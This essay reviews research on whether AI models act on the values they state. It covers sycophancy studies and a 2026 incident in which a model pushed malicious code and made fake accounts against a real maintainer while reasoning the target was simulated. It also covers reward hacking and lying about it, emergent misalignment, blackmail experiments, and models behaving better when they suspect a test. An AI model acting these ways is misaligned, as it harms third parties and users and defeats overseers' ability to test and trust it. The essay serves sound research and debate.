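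In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the values that the company's Claude models display in everyday use. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and removed those that were mostly about facts, which left 308,210. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude itself read the conversations and list the values that its replies displayed. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or appropriate that seemed to influence a reply. For example, Claude might display "personal agency" by suggesting that a user reshape a job that didn't suit them. Human reviewers who checked the method found the lists accurate 98.8 percent of the time.

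The lists contained 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. Other values, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, depended on the subject.

Huang and colleagues also recorded how Claude responded to the values that users expressed, which appeared in 64.3 percent of conversations. Claude supported them in 42.7 percent of all conversations, or about two-thirds of those in which users expressed values, and resisted them in 5.4 percent, or about one in twelve. It supported values such as community building unusually often. Strong resistance was most typical when users expressed "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", often while trying to get harmful material. Claude itself expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", mostly in about one conversation in 10,000, and in some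 of those cases users seemed to have gotten around its safeguards.

Critics can fairly cite this as a large record of mostly good conduct. However, few of the conversations gave Claude any reason to behave badly, and helping someone write a cover letter tells us little about what Claude would do if it had such a reason. Huang and colleagues also warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own replies. The most common values are also those of a good employee, which suit Carlsmith's aim of an AI that follows instructions safely much better than they would suit an AI that decides what the future should contain.

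### Siding with the user

Claude displayed the same value as the user 20.1 percent of the time when it supported the user's values, compared with 1.2 percent when it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or flattery. Telling the two apart requires cases where the user is in the wrong.

Myra Cheng and colleagues found such cases on the Reddit forum where users vote on whether a poster has behaved badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026), they gave eleven models posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51 percent of cases. Across several kinds of request, the models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did.

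A forum can misjudge a conflict, and some of those writers may have deserved more sympathy than they got. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related study by Cheng's group, avoids this problem by giving a model the same conflict from each side. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not to blame. No single view of the conflict supports both answers, so the models either set their judgment aside or never formed one that was independent of who was asking.

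Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with more than 1,600 people. Those who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated those answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. Developers who train a model on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward flattery. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account of an urge to please, but it also makes the failure easy to understand, because users approve of the flattery.

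### Stated values and chosen actions

A more direct method is to ask a model what it values and then give it a choice. Shen, Clark and Mitra did this in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). The title refers to a finding in psychology that people often don't act on the values they state, for example when they say they care about the environment. The study covered every combination of 56 values, twelve countries and eleven topics, such as health or work. Each combination had one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. In one task, a model rated how far it agreed with a value for a given country and topic. In the other, it chose between the two actions.

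The models' choices often did not match their stated values, and the size of the gap varied with the model and the setting. The test provides limited evidence about motives. Choosing between two actions is still answering a question, so the study compares two kinds of statement. Someone can also sincerely hold a value without always acting on it, because other values matter too.

Tests with simulated agents come closer to measuring how models act. Libert and colleagues, whose own paraphrases greatly changed models' decisions, report that rewording an insider-trading scenario could change how often a model broke the law by up to 88.7 percentage points. They also cite a 2025 study in which giving dangerous tools more harmless-sounding names made models significantly more likely to use them. In another study, on blackmail, whether the instructions gave the agent a name or called it "the AI system"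 had a larger effect than removing the goal conflict meant to induce blackmail.

These results don't fit a simple picture in which a model has a secret goal and waits for a chance to pursue it. Such a model would have no reason to blackmail people less because of what it was called in its instructions. The results also don't fit a picture in which a model's stated values determine what it does.

### An attack the model called harmful

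In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some models had acted against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity challenge. The models had internet access, and some safeguards were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such actions in ten of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the challenge and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

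During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. If it believed this, the fault lay in its beliefs, not its values. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They reconstructed the situation just before the attack and simulated every later response from the outside world. In the model's summary of its earlier work, they added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the plan.

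With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every run, even with sixteen facts. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition worked far better than the knowledge that a person would be hurt, much as instructions had in the earlier experiment on insider trading.

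Of the six other models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Claude models, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

This looks a good deal like Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want and does something else. But depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have had the relevant knowledge without using it, just as a person who would condemn reckless driving can speed to an appointment without thinking about pedestrians.

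When models did consider the question, they often argued that the danger wasn't real. One argument was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant suggested the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, which Mythos 5 used more than any other model they compared. All fifteen supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they admit that their evidence for the motive is indirect.

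Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems after a testing partner told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic found the same two faults in these cases, a tendency to dismiss evidence that the surroundings were real and a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. A machine with no concern for people would seem to have no need for excuses. But training may have rewarded reasoning that sounds acceptable, in which case the excuses show only that the model has learned what sounds acceptable.

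Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated challenges to see how common the behavior was. They recorded how often each model tried to attack an outsider and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
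| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 deserves less credit for it. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might go ahead. The rate did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's result is hard to interpret because Astra usually described the responses it was getting as fabricated.

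### How often agents cheat

Few agents get the chance to attack a stranger's software, but nearly all of them can cheat at their work by satisfying the check on a task without properly doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents do this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent was asked to free up space on shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

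GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, and two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. All these models presumably know that one shouldn't delete a colleague's file, since far weaker models can answer such questions, so differences in moral knowledge are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Differences in training are a more likely explanation. This supports the defenders' distinction between knowing values and pursuing them, but also the critics' view that developers can influence whether models pursue them.

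The low scores may not carry over to other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated without any example to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent did. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated, so rejection gave little protection. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also lasted. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at, 70 percent of the agents that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

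People also cheat more when they see others get away with it, though rarely to this extent. A model that saw a teammate's work presumably still knew that cheating is wrong, but its idea of what the task called for had probably changed. That idea is a much less stable guide than a commitment to honest work.

AISI tested five models for cheating in July 2026 and found it in all of them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 percent, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI did not conclude that the models intended to deceive anyone as a person might. But a false answer is equally misleading to anyone trying to learn a model's values by asking, whatever caused it.

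### How a little training can change conduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed how easily a model's conduct can change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

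In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model almost never gave misaligned answers, so the flawed code alone was not responsible. The harm arose because the original examples implied that the assistant would quietly sabotage the person it was supposed to help.

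In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), another paper from Betley's group, models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure, though nobody had trained them to describe it. A small amount of training had greatly changed the models' conduct while leaving at least some of the relevant knowledge in place. This is strong evidence for the defenders' view that a model's knowledge is separate from its conduct.

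Yudkowsky nevertheless thought the result might be the best AI news of 2025 up to that point. It suggested to him that good things, even writing secure code, had become tangled together in the model's preferences. If so, errors in a goal are not independent, contrary to the assumption in the calculation about thousand-bit goals, and a model is less likely to end up with nearly all of human values and one fatal gap. The same connection also means that one bad lesson can spread to everything else.

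Repairing the damage can be as quick as causing it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced the effect largely to patterns of activation that correspond to a misaligned character, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. These results suggest that the model switched between characters it knew from human text, which is roughly what the critics would expect, but also that its good conduct may not be deeply rooted.

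Learning to cheat can lead to other bad behavior in the same way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took a model that had learned how to cheat on real programming tasks and trained it on those tasks. As it began to cheat, it also became willing to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behavior disappeared. As with the class on computer security, the same acts led to much less bad behavior elsewhere when they didn't imply bad character.

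Ordinary training may also teach a model to care about its grade. Hubinger's rival goal, "do whatever the raters will approve of", usually leads to the same action as "do what is good for people", so good behavior does not show which goal a model has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

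This is the kind of test that Soares asked for, and its result supports the defenders. It also shows the change taking place during training, which a comparison of finished models cannot do. However, the run used reinforcement learning without any safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the tendency would remain in a model that had been through a developer's full training process.

### Rival readings of the record

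The defenders see these cases as examples of knowledge without the right motive. Mythos 5 attacked even though it could say that the attack would hurt someone. Models that can recognize bad conduct still tell each party to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. In each case, the model seems to be pursuing something that training rewarded, such as finishing a task or pleasing a user, despite what it knows about human values.

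Critics reply that the failures are exceptions with understandable causes. Carlsmith sorts the bad incidents known by late 2025 by the model's apparent goal. In most cases, this was to be helpful or harmless, to finish its task, or to play a recognizable character. A few cases might reflect a drive for power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal, particularly a long-term one, but he added that this could change quickly. The incidents of 2026 fit his list, since a model that attacks a stranger to finish a puzzle is pursuing a familiar goal, completing its task.

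A familiar motive can still be dangerous, since the worthless item in the example of the ten goods did not have to be exotic to ruin the future. Kovarik's view that current models care about people, but not yet robustly, fits this evidence better than the genie does.

Carlsmith's complaint that pessimists count the bad incidents and ignore the good behavior applies to much of the public evidence. One of his examples is Sydney, the Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023. People still cite its outbursts but rarely mention how few similar episodes have followed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is an extreme example. It collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model sorted the reports, nobody verified the events, and about 79 percent of the reports involved negligible or minor harm. Without knowing how many tasks went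 well, one can't tell whether 3,607 is a lot.

For its study of the four break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. That is a much better denominator, but it is still too large, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three of the four incidents. Mythos 5's nine bad runs out of 43 show how much higher the rate can be when a model is capable, has internet access and is stuck on a hard task. Those conditions are closer than an average conversation to the situation the fragility thesis describes.

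Critics can also point out that the models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 attempted the attack in at most 1 percent of AISI's simulated challenges, compared with 60 percent for Mythos 5. If better training caused the drop, developers found a serious fault in a model's conduct and largely corrected it within months.

### Models that suspect a test

The drop may have another cause, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their behavior. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified the challenge as an alignment test 45 percent of the time, and later Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether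 training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

Such scores can mislead. Suppose a model attacks in 40 percent of the runs in which it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 10 percent of runs, testers will record an attack rate of 36 percent. If an otherwise identical successor is suspicious in 90 percent of runs, they will record 4 percent. The second model looks nine times safer, but it is just as likely to attack when it suspects nothing, and people outside the laboratory wouldn't notice this until it met a situation that didn't look like a test.

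Earlier evidence suggests that the effect can be large. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where its output described the situation as real and 6.5 percent of runs where its output described it as a test. These descriptions may not have caused the difference, since whatever made a run look realistic could have affected both the description and the blackmail. Even so, the lower figure would be an unsafe estimate of how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real.

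Suspecting a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its targets are simulated might attack them as a player attacks characters in a game, but leave real people alone. Most of the models that AISI tested described the services they reached as real more often than as simulated, so such a belief probably doesn't explain the main results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 had said the same about a real maintainer.

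This limits Carlsmith's complaint. A model that suspects it is being tested has reason to behave well whatever its motives, so its good behavior is very weak evidence about them. Records of real use avoid part of this problem, but a model can also mistake real use for a test.
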